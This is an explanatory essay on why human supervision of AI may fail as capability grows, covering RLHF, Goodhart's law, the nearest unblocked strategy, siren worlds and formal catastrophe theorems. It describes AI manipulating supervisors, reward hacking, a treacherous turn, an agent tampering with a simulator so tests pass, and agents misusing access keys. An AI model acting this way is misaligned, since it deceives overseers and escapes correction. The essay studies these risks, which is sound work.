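# Human supervision of AI of doubtful alignment, and why manipulative actions become easier to find as capability grows

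## How people supervise an AI and why it works while the AI is weak

Human supervision of AI, or human oversight, means having people approve, rate or correct what an AI system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary means of reducing risk. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several older traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in weapons control to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply the judgements a system learns from.

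People often propose supervision as a safeguard for an AI whose goals are uncertain. They reason that bad goals will show up as bad actions, which a person checking the AI will refuse. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, accept that supervision works while the AI is weak but argue against relying on it. They expect it to fail as the AI grows more capable, because a more capable AI considers more actions and selects harder among them, and so finds actions that win approval by misleading the supervisor.

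### The supervision loop

In each round of supervision, the AI proposes an action, such as a sentence, a piece of code or a payment. A supervisor, meaning one or more people, scores it. The score determines whether anyone carries out the action, and developers also train the AI to produce more of what scored well.

People supervise an AI partly by approving its actions before it takes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how the large platforms for AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) have arrived at similar designs, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents it to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. People also supervise the AI through training, a slower and less visible process that pools many scores to change what the AI will propose next time.

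Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, described a simple version of the loop in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). His machine, the High-Rated Sentence Producer, outputs English sentences, and a human operator rates each one from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seemed. The operator can also type in hints about what is wanted, and the machine has some passive inputs, such as a webcam stream or a stored copy of the internet.

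Yudkowsky deliberately made the AI tame. It has no hidden goals and aims only for a high rating. It does not plan beyond the current sentence, and it is not clever enough to seize the rating button in a single round. He thought the problems this excludes make up at least 90% of the real difficulty. The remaining problems are those that the loop itself causes when everything inside the AI goes to plan.

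The *true value* of an action, V, is how good the action is by the supervisor's own informed standards. The *score*, U, is the rating it receives. Suppose the machine writes a sentence of investment advice, and the operator is impressed and rates it 90, but would have rated it 40 knowing everything relevant. Then U is 90, V is 40, and the score exceeds the true value by 50. The operator never sees V, and bases the rating on an impression of the sentence.

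*False approval* is approval of an action that the supervisor would reject if fully informed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an example from a 2017 experiment, in which researchers used human ratings to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. The system found this position by trial and error, without any knowledge of the raters.

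### Reward models and RLHF

Rating every output by hand would take too many people, so developers use a model to rate outputs instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect human feedback on the AI's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In practice, developers repeat these steps.

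The feedback is usually a choice between two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the reason: people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A *reward model* is a model trained on such choices to predict them. It assigns each answer a number r, and in the usual form (the Bradley–Terry–Luce model) the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

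P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point above B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises this to about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Fitting the reward model means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

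The last step adjusts the AI to maximise

average r − τ × (KL divergence from the original model).

KL divergence measures how far the trained AI's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the AI may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting better at the task.

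RLHF, then, trains the AI on scores from a reward model that predicts the raters' choices, and those choices are themselves a proxy for what is good. More data can make the reward model's predictions more accurate, but it doesn't bring the raters' approval any closer to what is good. Casper and colleagues class this gap between approval and what is good as a fundamental limitation, meaning that no better version of RLHF would remove it.

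Human ratings are no longer the only source of scores. In a training plan for AI at about the level of a human expert, Anthropic combines human preferences, preferences generated by another model, and rewards for measured outcomes, with audits afterward. U can stand for any such mixture. How easily an AI can inflate U depends on what is in the mixture, since charm helps it less when it writes a program that has to pass a test than when it writes an essay that has to please a reader.

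### What "doubtful alignment" means

An AI is of doubtful alignment when people have seen it behave well but do not know why it does. Suppose that Yudkowsky's operator buys a sentence machine from someone else, without the guarantees about its inner workings, and it earns ratings in the nineties for a month. Four explanations would fit those ratings equally well. The machine may have learned to write true and useful sentences, or to write whatever gets a high number, which so far has meant true and useful sentences. It may have picked up a narrower habit, such as a confident tone, that happened to go along with usefulness in that month's questions. Or it may be behaving well only until it can pursue other goals despite its supervisor, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn.

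Developers cannot simply inspect an AI to find out whether it is aligned. They did not write its goals down; training shaped a neural network, and Ngo and colleagues call present networks effectively black boxes. Correcting the AI does not settle the question either. When a supervisor penalises a fault and the fault disappears, the AI may have improved, or it may have learned which faults go unnoticed.

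Yudkowsky's machine is built to write whatever gets a high score. The argument therefore applies to any AI that pursues its score, even one with no hostile aims.

### Why supervision works on a weak AI

Supervision of a weak AI works largely because the AI is weak. One reason is that a weak AI has few options. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* notes that developers give current systems limited means of acting, and that people check the outputs, especially where a mistake would be serious. An AI that can only suggest text to one reader, for example, has few ways to do damage.

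When an AI has so few options, most ways to score well are ways to do the task. Suppose the sentence machine is weak and the operator asks it how to treat a burn. It can produce sound advice, muddled advice or nonsense, and sound advice gets the highest rating. A falsehood would score higher only if the operator found it more convincing than the truth, and the machine lacks the skill to write one that convincing. U and V are still different quantities and may give different values to many middling sentences, but this does little harm as long as the top-rated sentence is also a good one.

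A weak AI's errors also tend to be easy to spot. Ngo and colleagues expect early attempts at reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, to be crude and easy to detect. The claw's trick depended on the camera's position, so a second camera would have exposed it. But how easy errors are to spot also depends on the kind of output. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers once had a single prediction or risk score to check. They then had to judge long texts and code with no one right answer, and now they face agents that take steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

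Supervision also works because a weak AI knows little about the person judging it. It may stumble on a flattering phrase, but it cannot choose the moments when the supervisor will miss a fault. Ngo and colleagues use the term *situational awareness* for the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances, including what one's supervisors are looking for. This protection was already weakening in 2023. A version of GPT-4 from March of that year correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. An AI would need such knowledge to exploit a rater, though it would also have to use it unprompted.

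Finally, people can undo a weak AI's mistakes. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that developers can collect new data and retrain the AI before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up with it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the AI's total shortfall, compared with an aligned AI, within a constant times ρk√T. With k = 1 and T = 10,000, this limit is a constant times 100ρ, whereas an AI that made every decision as badly as possible could lose up to 10,000ρ. The limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. Christiano can derive the bound only for a simpler class of models than neural networks, but he expects something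 similar to hold for neural networks.

Christiano's derivation also assumes a perfect objective, which in the terms used here means that U equals V. Retraining on more scores brings an AI into line with the score, so if the score wrongly favors some kind of action, retraining will reinforce that action. Christiano saw that low stakes alone do not ensure safety. Where people cannot understand what the AI is doing, things can go wrong in thousands of small steps, none of which anyone would think to reverse.

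Some of these conditions no longer hold in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure could reflect careful review as well as people who have stopped reading. Anthropic takes it as a sign that people can come to approve requests out of habit. The company has since changed the default to a mode that lets the agent work longer without interruption.

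### The safety test objection

If supervision works while the AI is weak, developers might use that period to find out whether it is safe. John Danaher, a legal scholar who has written at length on Bostrom's arguments, summarised this idea as the *safety test objection*. On this view, if developers test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only when it behaves well, the released AI should pose no threat to humanity's survival. Makers of self-driving cars proceed in much this way. A similar argument relies on low capability instead of a constrained environment. Developers would watch the AI while it is weak and let it become strong only if it behaves well.

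Alignment theorists begin their reply with what a test can establish. If 3,000 random draws from a barrel turn up no black ball, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one ball in a thousand is black. That result alone doesn't support the same conclusion about a different barrel, and an AI that has become more capable, or has left its constraints, may be like a different barrel. The count can also be wrong when the supervisor judges the colours, because a bad action that the supervisor mistakenly approves is recorded as a white ball.

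The reply gives two reasons to think that evidence from weaker AIs may not apply to stronger ones. A stronger AI chooses from a wider set of actions, and an AI that understands it is being tested may behave well because of the test. The reply needs specific reasons like these because the mere possibility that the future will differ from the past is not enough. That possibility doesn't make us doubt, for example, that electrons will behave tomorrow as they do today.

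*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the same AI's measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI made their test conditions as close to real use as they could. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by half or more, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts. But one kind of reward hacking was 21 times as common after release as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 against 1.7. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better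 engineering might remove.

The safety test objection is right that careful tests on realistic cases predict behaviour in similar cases. But Williams and colleagues tested the model that OpenAI was about to release, on conversations much like those it would meet. The objection depends on using tests of a weak AI to predict the behaviour of a much stronger one, whose options the testers may not be able to list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes the more modest view that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure.

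Danaher objected to this reply in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. If an AI's good conduct might always be a pretence, no amount of observation could show that the AI is safe. Danaher compared the position with that of believers who hold that any evil in the world may serve some good beyond human understanding. The objection is strong against the treacherous turn, which predicts good behaviour right up to the moment it stops, but much weaker against the worry about a wider set of actions. That failure doesn't require the AI to wait or plot, and researchers can look for it where they can measure both the score and the true value. The gap between the two should grow as AI systems become more capable or select harder on the score.

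### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case against relying on supervision runs as follows.

1. A supervisor scores actions by how they appear, so among all possible actions there are some that score higher than their true value warrants, including some that earn false approval.
2. While an AI is weak, few such actions are within its reach, and the highest-scoring action it can find is usually a good one.
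3. As an AI grows more capable its set of options widens, and the new options include manipulative actions, which gain approval by working on the supervisor's beliefs, feelings or view of events.
4. The harder a process selects for a high score, the more it favours actions whose score exceeds their true value.
5. Human judgement has weaknesses that such actions can exploit, and it does not grow stronger in step with the AI.
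6. Training, or the AI's own planning, does in fact search for whatever scores highest with the supervisor, and so will find these actions once they are within reach.
7. Good behaviour while the AI was weak is not strong evidence against any of this, because the stronger AI may be a different barrel.
8. No available remedy, whether it strengthens the supervisor or limits the search, keeps the highest-scoring actions good as capability grows.

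Therefore, even if an AI of doubtful alignment is safe under human supervision while it is weak, at some level of capability it will get its supervisor to approve actions that the supervisor would reject if fully informed.

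## How a wider range of possible actions brings manipulative ones within reach

An AI that always takes its highest-scoring option can become harmful just by gaining more options, even if its goal and the way it chooses stay the same. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article from a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with a deliberately simple fable.

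Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first the AI has few options and can get smiles only by doing its assigned tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and learns that tickling people also makes them smile. The programmers change its goal so that smiles from tickling no longer count. Later, after reading Wikipedia, the AI works out that heroin would make people extremely happy by its goal's definition. Eventually it turns every reachable galaxy into tiny molecular machines that have no feelings but meet that definition using as few resources as possible.

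Some made-up numbers show what changes from stage to stage.

| What the AI has gained | New option | Score (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | Do assigned tasks well | 10 | +5 |
| Simple robots | Tickle people | 30 | −1 |
| Knowledge of people and drugs | Administer heroin | 1,000 | −500 |

Doing the tasks well is as valuable at the last stage as at the first, but it no longer gets the top score. Adding options can lower the true value of the top-scoring option, but never the top score itself, because the previous best option is still available. A supervisor who watched only the scores would think the AI was improving at every stage.

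New options can also be good ones. A more capable AI is usually better at its assigned tasks too, and if doing them brilliantly scored 2,000, it would choose that over the heroin. So the fable shows only that adding options can change the top-scoring action from good to bad. Whether it does depends on how common the bad high-scoring options are, how readily the AI finds them, and whether they outscore the best honest work.

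### The condition in symbols

Let Π₁ be the narrow set of policies (plans of action) that the AI can think of at first, and Π₂ the wider set it can think of later. Let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and π₂ the policy in Π₂ with the highest expected U. Set the zero of V at the value of never running the AI at all. Arbital's condition then comes to this:

E[V | π₁] > 0, but E[V | π₂] < 0.

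Running the AI leaves people better off while it chooses from Π₁ but worse off once it chooses from Π₂, even though U is the same function in both cases.

Arbital's full version also includes what the programmers and the AI expect. At the earlier time, both expect π₁ to turn out well by human standards. At the later time, the AI expects π₂ to turn out badly by those standards but pursues it anyway because it aims at U. A treacherous turn differs only in that the AI already expects a bad outcome at the earlier time, while the programmers still expect a good one. The fable becomes a treacherous turn at the heroin stage, when the AI remembers what the programmers did after the tickling, predicts they would do it again, and behaves as reassuringly as it can until they are unable to stop it.

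Before the AI had the robots, by contrast, even a perfect reading of its intentions would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a patch leaves the nearest unblocked strategy

The programmers ruled out the tickling. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a similar AI through a long series of such fixes. The programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and subtract 100 points for that. When it gets a little smarter, it plans to use cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it starts thinking about how to invent a new one. They manage to define and penalise forcibly administering any psychoactive drug. It then considers building a separate machine to do this, later paying humans to do it, and later still running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies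 with the rubbish, and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it.

In round i, the AI has a goal Uᵢ, and the best policy it can find is Xᵢ, which people dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, so the new goal is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ. Behaviour improves until the option set next widens. The new best policy Xᵢ₊₁ then resembles Xᵢ, with just enough changed to escape Pᵢ. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, explains in *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* why the two policies tend to be so similar. The AI tried the banned behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too.

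Arbital lists three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that if one option is blocked, it can find a similar one. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the similar options. And people must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because it has only nine squares and one can check that no other square plays the same part as a banned centre. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a chess program can have an exact definition of checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

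A reader of Armstrong's post gave a real example, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised its own rules of thumb. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval wargame. The game's rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's rules of thumb led to using warships as tenders, which could trade places with damaged front-line ships. The game's rules explicitly allowed this, but people had tried it only in desperation. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that the exchange took time. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid slowing the fleet.

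But patches can be broader. Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A better design would treat each ban as evidence of a broader rule against breaking vases. Another reader pointed out that a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase does not conclude that he may break the blue ones. Neural networks also generalise, and they often learn a simple rule that fits the examples, which helps when that rule is the intended one.

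An AI under human supervision may not learn the broad lesson behind its patches, because "Do whatever the supervisor will approve" is a short rule that also fits every patch the supervisor has made. Armstrong asks whether developers can get an AI to learn the broad lesson instead of learning to manipulate the human, and he leaves the question open.

An experiment in *Win by Silence* (July 2026) gives patching some support. An AI revised plans to raise their score, and could do so by leaving out required work. The researchers added a gate that withheld the score of any plan with such gaps and listed what was missing. After the gate withheld a score, the next revision filled the gaps in 47 of 54 cases (87%). With the gate, the AI produced complete plans that beat the starting score in 13 of 26 test cases, compared with 1 of 26 in the other arm of the experiment. But in 17 of the 26, it still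 at some point wrote a plan that beat the starting score by leaving out required work. The gate also detects missing work only if someone has put it on the list of requirements, and the researchers treat an AI that can edit the list as a separate threat.

Developers can sometimes make an exploit impossible, which is better than penalizing it. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an agent cannot exploit the stored answers to its test because it cannot inspect them. Restricting access works for files and permissions, but it is much harder to stop an AI from manipulating a supervisor's judgement, because the AI has to show people something for them to approve.

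Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, agreed with its reasoning but doubted that it described anything people would build. He thought a system that maximises X, with an ad hoc penalty for some bad ways of getting X, was "totally doomed", and he took the argument as a reason to avoid designs with an explicit, directly specified goal. Yudkowsky replied that advanced AIs of other designs, including ones built to act on human approval, would probably also end up maximising something over a rich space of options. They therefore disagree about which systems would do this, but neither expects a list of penalties to hold in a system that does.

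### The arithmetic of discovery

Even rare options become hard to avoid in a large enough set. Suppose that one action in a million is harmful and yet would win approval, and that the AI considers n actions drawn at random. Each draw misses such actions with probability 1 − p, where p is one in a million, and all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

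1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Actions considered (n) | Chance of at least one harmful, approved action |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The share of bad actions is the same in every row of the table, but people who tested the AI while it considered a thousand actions would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Even if they ran the test a hundred times, they would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing.

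The number of options grows quickly when an AI makes plans instead of choosing single actions. With ten choices at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans, a million six-step plans and ten million seven-step plans. On the figures above, moving from three-step to seven-step plans would raise an AI's chance of finding a harmful plan that its human supervisor would approve from 0.1% to near certainty. If the AI also learned to see twenty choices at each step instead of ten, the number of seven-step plans would rise from 10 million to 1.28 billion.

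These calculations depend on assumptions that may not hold. Many long plans are near-copies of one another, so considering ten million of them amounts to fewer than ten million independent draws. The share of plans that are both harmful and approved may also differ between short plans and long ones, and no one has measured it for either. Even if the AI finds such a plan, it will choose it only if the plan outscores everything else it has found.

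### Searching with a purpose

The calculation also assumes that the AI samples at random, which probably makes it too reassuring. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and someone trying them at random will need about a million attempts on average. Someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most sixty. The right combination is just as rare, but the clicks signal partial progress. Ratings can give an AI the same kind of signal. If a slightly more flattering answer earns a slightly higher rating, the AI can move towards a very flattering one in small steps, without having to find it by chance.

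Yudkowsky's example is the early web. Pages with omelette recipes tended to contain the word "omelet", so a search engine could find them by counting how often a page used it. The count was U and the quality of the recipe was V. This worked at first because ordinary authors wrote for readers, and their pages covered a small part of all possible text, in which a high U usually meant a high V. Pages that just repeated "omelet omelet omelet", with a high U and a very low V, did not yet exist. Then people selling Viagra learned how the ranking worked and wrote such pages, because they were searching through every page they could imagine for one that would rank high.

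The buffer overflow attack in computer security is a more extreme case. The attacker sends a program an input too large for the space set aside for it, and the excess overwrites the part of memory that determines which instruction runs next. To gain full control, the attacker needs the new value to point to exactly the right place. Yudkowsky observes that random inputs might not do this once before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can construct an input that does. A program's long record of behaving well on ordinary input is therefore very weak evidence that it is secure.

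An attacker may also exploit facts that the defender doesn't know. Rowhammer, for example, changes protected data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory until a stored bit flips. An engineer who read the attack code without knowing about this quirk of the hardware would see no reason for it to work. Similarly, a supervisor might examine a manipulative action closely and still not see how it works, if it relies on a feature of human psychology that the AI has learned from data and the supervisor has never heard of.

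Current AIs sometimes complete tasks in ways their users did not have in mind. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, AIs on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or violate security boundaries to succeed. The writer had seen this only occasionally, though others had reported it too. These actions are ways of getting a task done, and they don't by themselves show that an AI is looking for ways to mislead its supervisor.

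### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Armstrong asked what happens when a human inspector chooses which of several whole futures to bring about. He begins with an evil superintelligent AI that its makers have confined to designing future worlds and writing instructions for creating them. People inspect the designs, and if they approve one, the instructions create exactly that world. The AI must do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

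The AI would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which seems irresistibly attractive but hides something hideous. He imagines being won over by one that at first looks complicated and rather frightening, with a hint of something more. When he follows the hint, he seems to learn what he has always valued, and each doubt turns into further confirmation. The suffering is hidden in complexity that his mind will never reach. It can stay hidden because any set of inspection criteria, including every clever follow-up question the inspector might think of, is far simpler than a universe.

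Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. If an evil designer could find a siren world, that world was already among the possible ones, so a search that ranked all possible worlds by the same criteria would find it too, without any malice.

He also considers the hopeful reply that being happy may be easier than faking happiness, since a siren world has to contain both its horrors and a vast apparatus to conceal them. Good worlds might then greatly outnumber siren worlds, and the world that best passed inspection would probably be good.

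Armstrong argues that a search for a good world can produce a bad one without any hidden evil. A *marketing world* is one that does everything possible to impress the inspector, and it may be terrible in other respects because the search didn't take them into account. A good world will seldom score as well, because happy people don't spend all their time showing observers that they are happy. He imagines two superintelligences whose worlds an outside observer will grade on a scale they both know. One has a population of independent, happy people whom it doesn't coerce. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything, so it is better placed to get the top grade. Extra checks don't remove the difficulty, because requiring worlds to pass a summary, then an automated test, then a human inspection selects for worlds that suit all three.

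A commenter objected that although the best-looking world is probably not the best one, it need not be worse than average. If appearance and quality were unrelated among acceptable-looking worlds, choosing the best-looking one would be no worse on average than choosing at random. The objection is fair, and working out how selection affects expected value requires the mathematics of imperfect scores. Armstrong's conclusion requires that the last gains in appearance come at the expense of something the inspector cares about but has not checked. The puppets are an example of this trade-off, but they do not prove that it is general.

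In the comments, Armstrong used illustrative figures to show how far one could safely search. He assumed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Someone draws worlds at random and takes the top-ranked one. Any deceptive world in the sample would outrank the acceptable ones, which would outrank the rest. Armstrong suggested drawing 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. With 10¹⁰¹ draws, one expects ten acceptable worlds, and the chance of a deceptive one is about 1 in 10¹⁹.

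The discovery formula gives a safe range of about 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹¹⁸ draws, within which the sample has a more than 99% chance of containing an acceptable world and a less than 1% chance of containing a deceptive one. Below that range the search usually fails, and well above it the search usually ends in deception. The range is so wide only because Armstrong assumed that deceptive worlds are 10²⁰ times rarer than acceptable ones. They must be at least 460 times rarer for any number of draws to meet both standards. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the calculation doesn't hold if the worlds come from something that designs them to rank high. Armstrong's suggested remedies also rely on searching less.

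### A formal model of large outcome spaces

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless its goal contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In the paper's model, the designer's true reward for each outcome corresponds to V. The designer cannot write this reward down exactly and so gives the agent a proxy, which corresponds to U. The agent learns how its environment works and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

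One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do such damage, since it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

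Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best one can expect from a policy chosen without knowing the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* is the best one can expect from a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's, such as a superintelligent robot that maximises some random function of its camera images. They consider settings where the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold s set between the two.

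Their main theorem puts a floor under the information that a safe proxy must contain:

bits about the true reward ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a measures attainability. It is the highest chance, for any outcome, that an agent which knew its environment could bring that outcome about, where each outcome's chance is averaged over the environments the agent might be in. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability s and one whose probability of heads is slightly above the primordial value. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

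In a simplified case, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the threshold is a 50% chance of safety. D is then about 4 bits and 1/a is a million, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits. The factor of a million arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will take the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. For a 50% chance of safety, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in half of the million groups.

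A rater's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so this case would take at least 4 million choices, a large but not impossible number. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the far larger amounts of information that Marklund and colleagues expect in practice. For the coding agent, they estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

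The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Human values are not like that, and reward models generalise from one case to another. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes with the same reward into cells. The multiplier then depends on how attainable the cells are. Marklund and colleagues argue that it stays just as large if the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. That is a demanding assumption. A broad cell such as "the grid runs normally and nobody has tampered with the safety settings" might be attainable in almost every environment, which would bring the multiplier close to one.

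The designer in this model also fixes the proxy before the agent starts to learn. Marklund and colleagues grant that a designer can typically patch a reward function against any particular failure after identifying it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. A supervisor who keeps scoring the AI's actions doesn't need such a list, and they leave the question of when continual updating averts catastrophe to future work. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the supervision loop. It comes closer to applying when the AI's actions mislead the supervisor, because the updates then carry little information about the true reward.

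A third result, Goldilocks' law, concerns weaker agents. As long as some uninformed policies are better than others, there is some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation at which the agent does better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem does not provide a way to find that degree.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a similar set-up for language models. A prompt makes a random share of all possible responses admissible, much as the environment makes some outcomes attainable. The AI then picks among the admissible responses using what it has learned from M human comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward grows no faster than roughly the square root of log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that upper limit by only about 40%.

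## What stronger selection does to an imperfect score

A wide option set becomes dangerous only when something picks the bad options out of it. In the supervision loop the score does the picking, so the danger depends on how the score goes wrong among the options at the very top. Write the score as

U = V + D,

where V is an action's true value and D is the supervisor's error. An action can score highly because it is good or because the supervisor overrates it, and anyone who selects for high U selects for both.

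This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how bad the measure becomes. That depends on D, and the result can range from mildly disappointing to disastrous.

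### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that V and D are independent and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero. The expected true value of an action with score u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

On average, a score divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. Yudkowsky worked through two cases in the comment that describes his sentence machine. If both variances are 1, an action with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. If the error's variance is 10, an action with a score of 11 has an expected true value of 1, and the other 10 is error. That is still better than the average action, which has a true value of 0.

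These are averages, and a particular winning action can do worse. It has about a 2% chance of being below average in the first case and about a 15% chance in the second.

The table uses the same formula, with var(V) set to 1, to give the expected score and true value of the top-scoring action as the AI considers more actions.

| Actions considered | Score, var(D) = 1 | True value | Score, var(D) = 10 | True value |
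|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 1.5 |

With the larger error, going from ten actions to a million raises the winner's score by 11 points but its true value by only 1. The winner falls further short of its score as the number of actions grows, but the supervisor still gets a better action. Harder selection therefore favours overrated actions, as the argument against supervision claims, without doing harm in this case. The commenter who told Armstrong that the best-looking world need not be worse than average was right about this case.

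Errors are often not independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two be correlated while keeping both normal. If c is the covariance of V and D, the fraction in the formula becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(D) + 2c).

They prove that as long as var(V) is larger than var(D), the true value of the selected actions still rises without limit. If the errors are larger and negatively correlated with true value, the fraction can turn negative. For example, if var(V) = 1, var(D) = 9 and c = −2, it is −1/6, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a sixth of a point. But such a score would be misleading even among ordinary actions, and testing it on a few dozen of them would probably reveal the problem.

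So if V and D are jointly normal, strengthening selection either always helps or always hurts. The argument against supervision predicts instead that selection helps a weak AI's users and harms a strong AI's users. If that prediction is right, the joint distribution of V and D must be far from normal.

### How selection can turn harmful

Yudkowsky suggested that if the supervisor's errors vary much more in some parts of the option set than in others, selecting for high scores steers towards the parts where the supervisor's judgement is worst. A made-up example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 actions are ordinary, and that for these the true value V and the supervisor's error D each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining one in 1,000 concerns a subject that the supervisor barely understands. For those actions, the true value has a mean of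 −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the supervisor's error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Lowest score accepted | Share of actions accepted | Share of these from the unfamiliar subject | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | under 0.1% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 59 | 0.7% | +1.7 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,800 | 22% | +1.5 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 78% | −1.3 |
| 7 | 1 in 40,000 | 99% | −2.5 |

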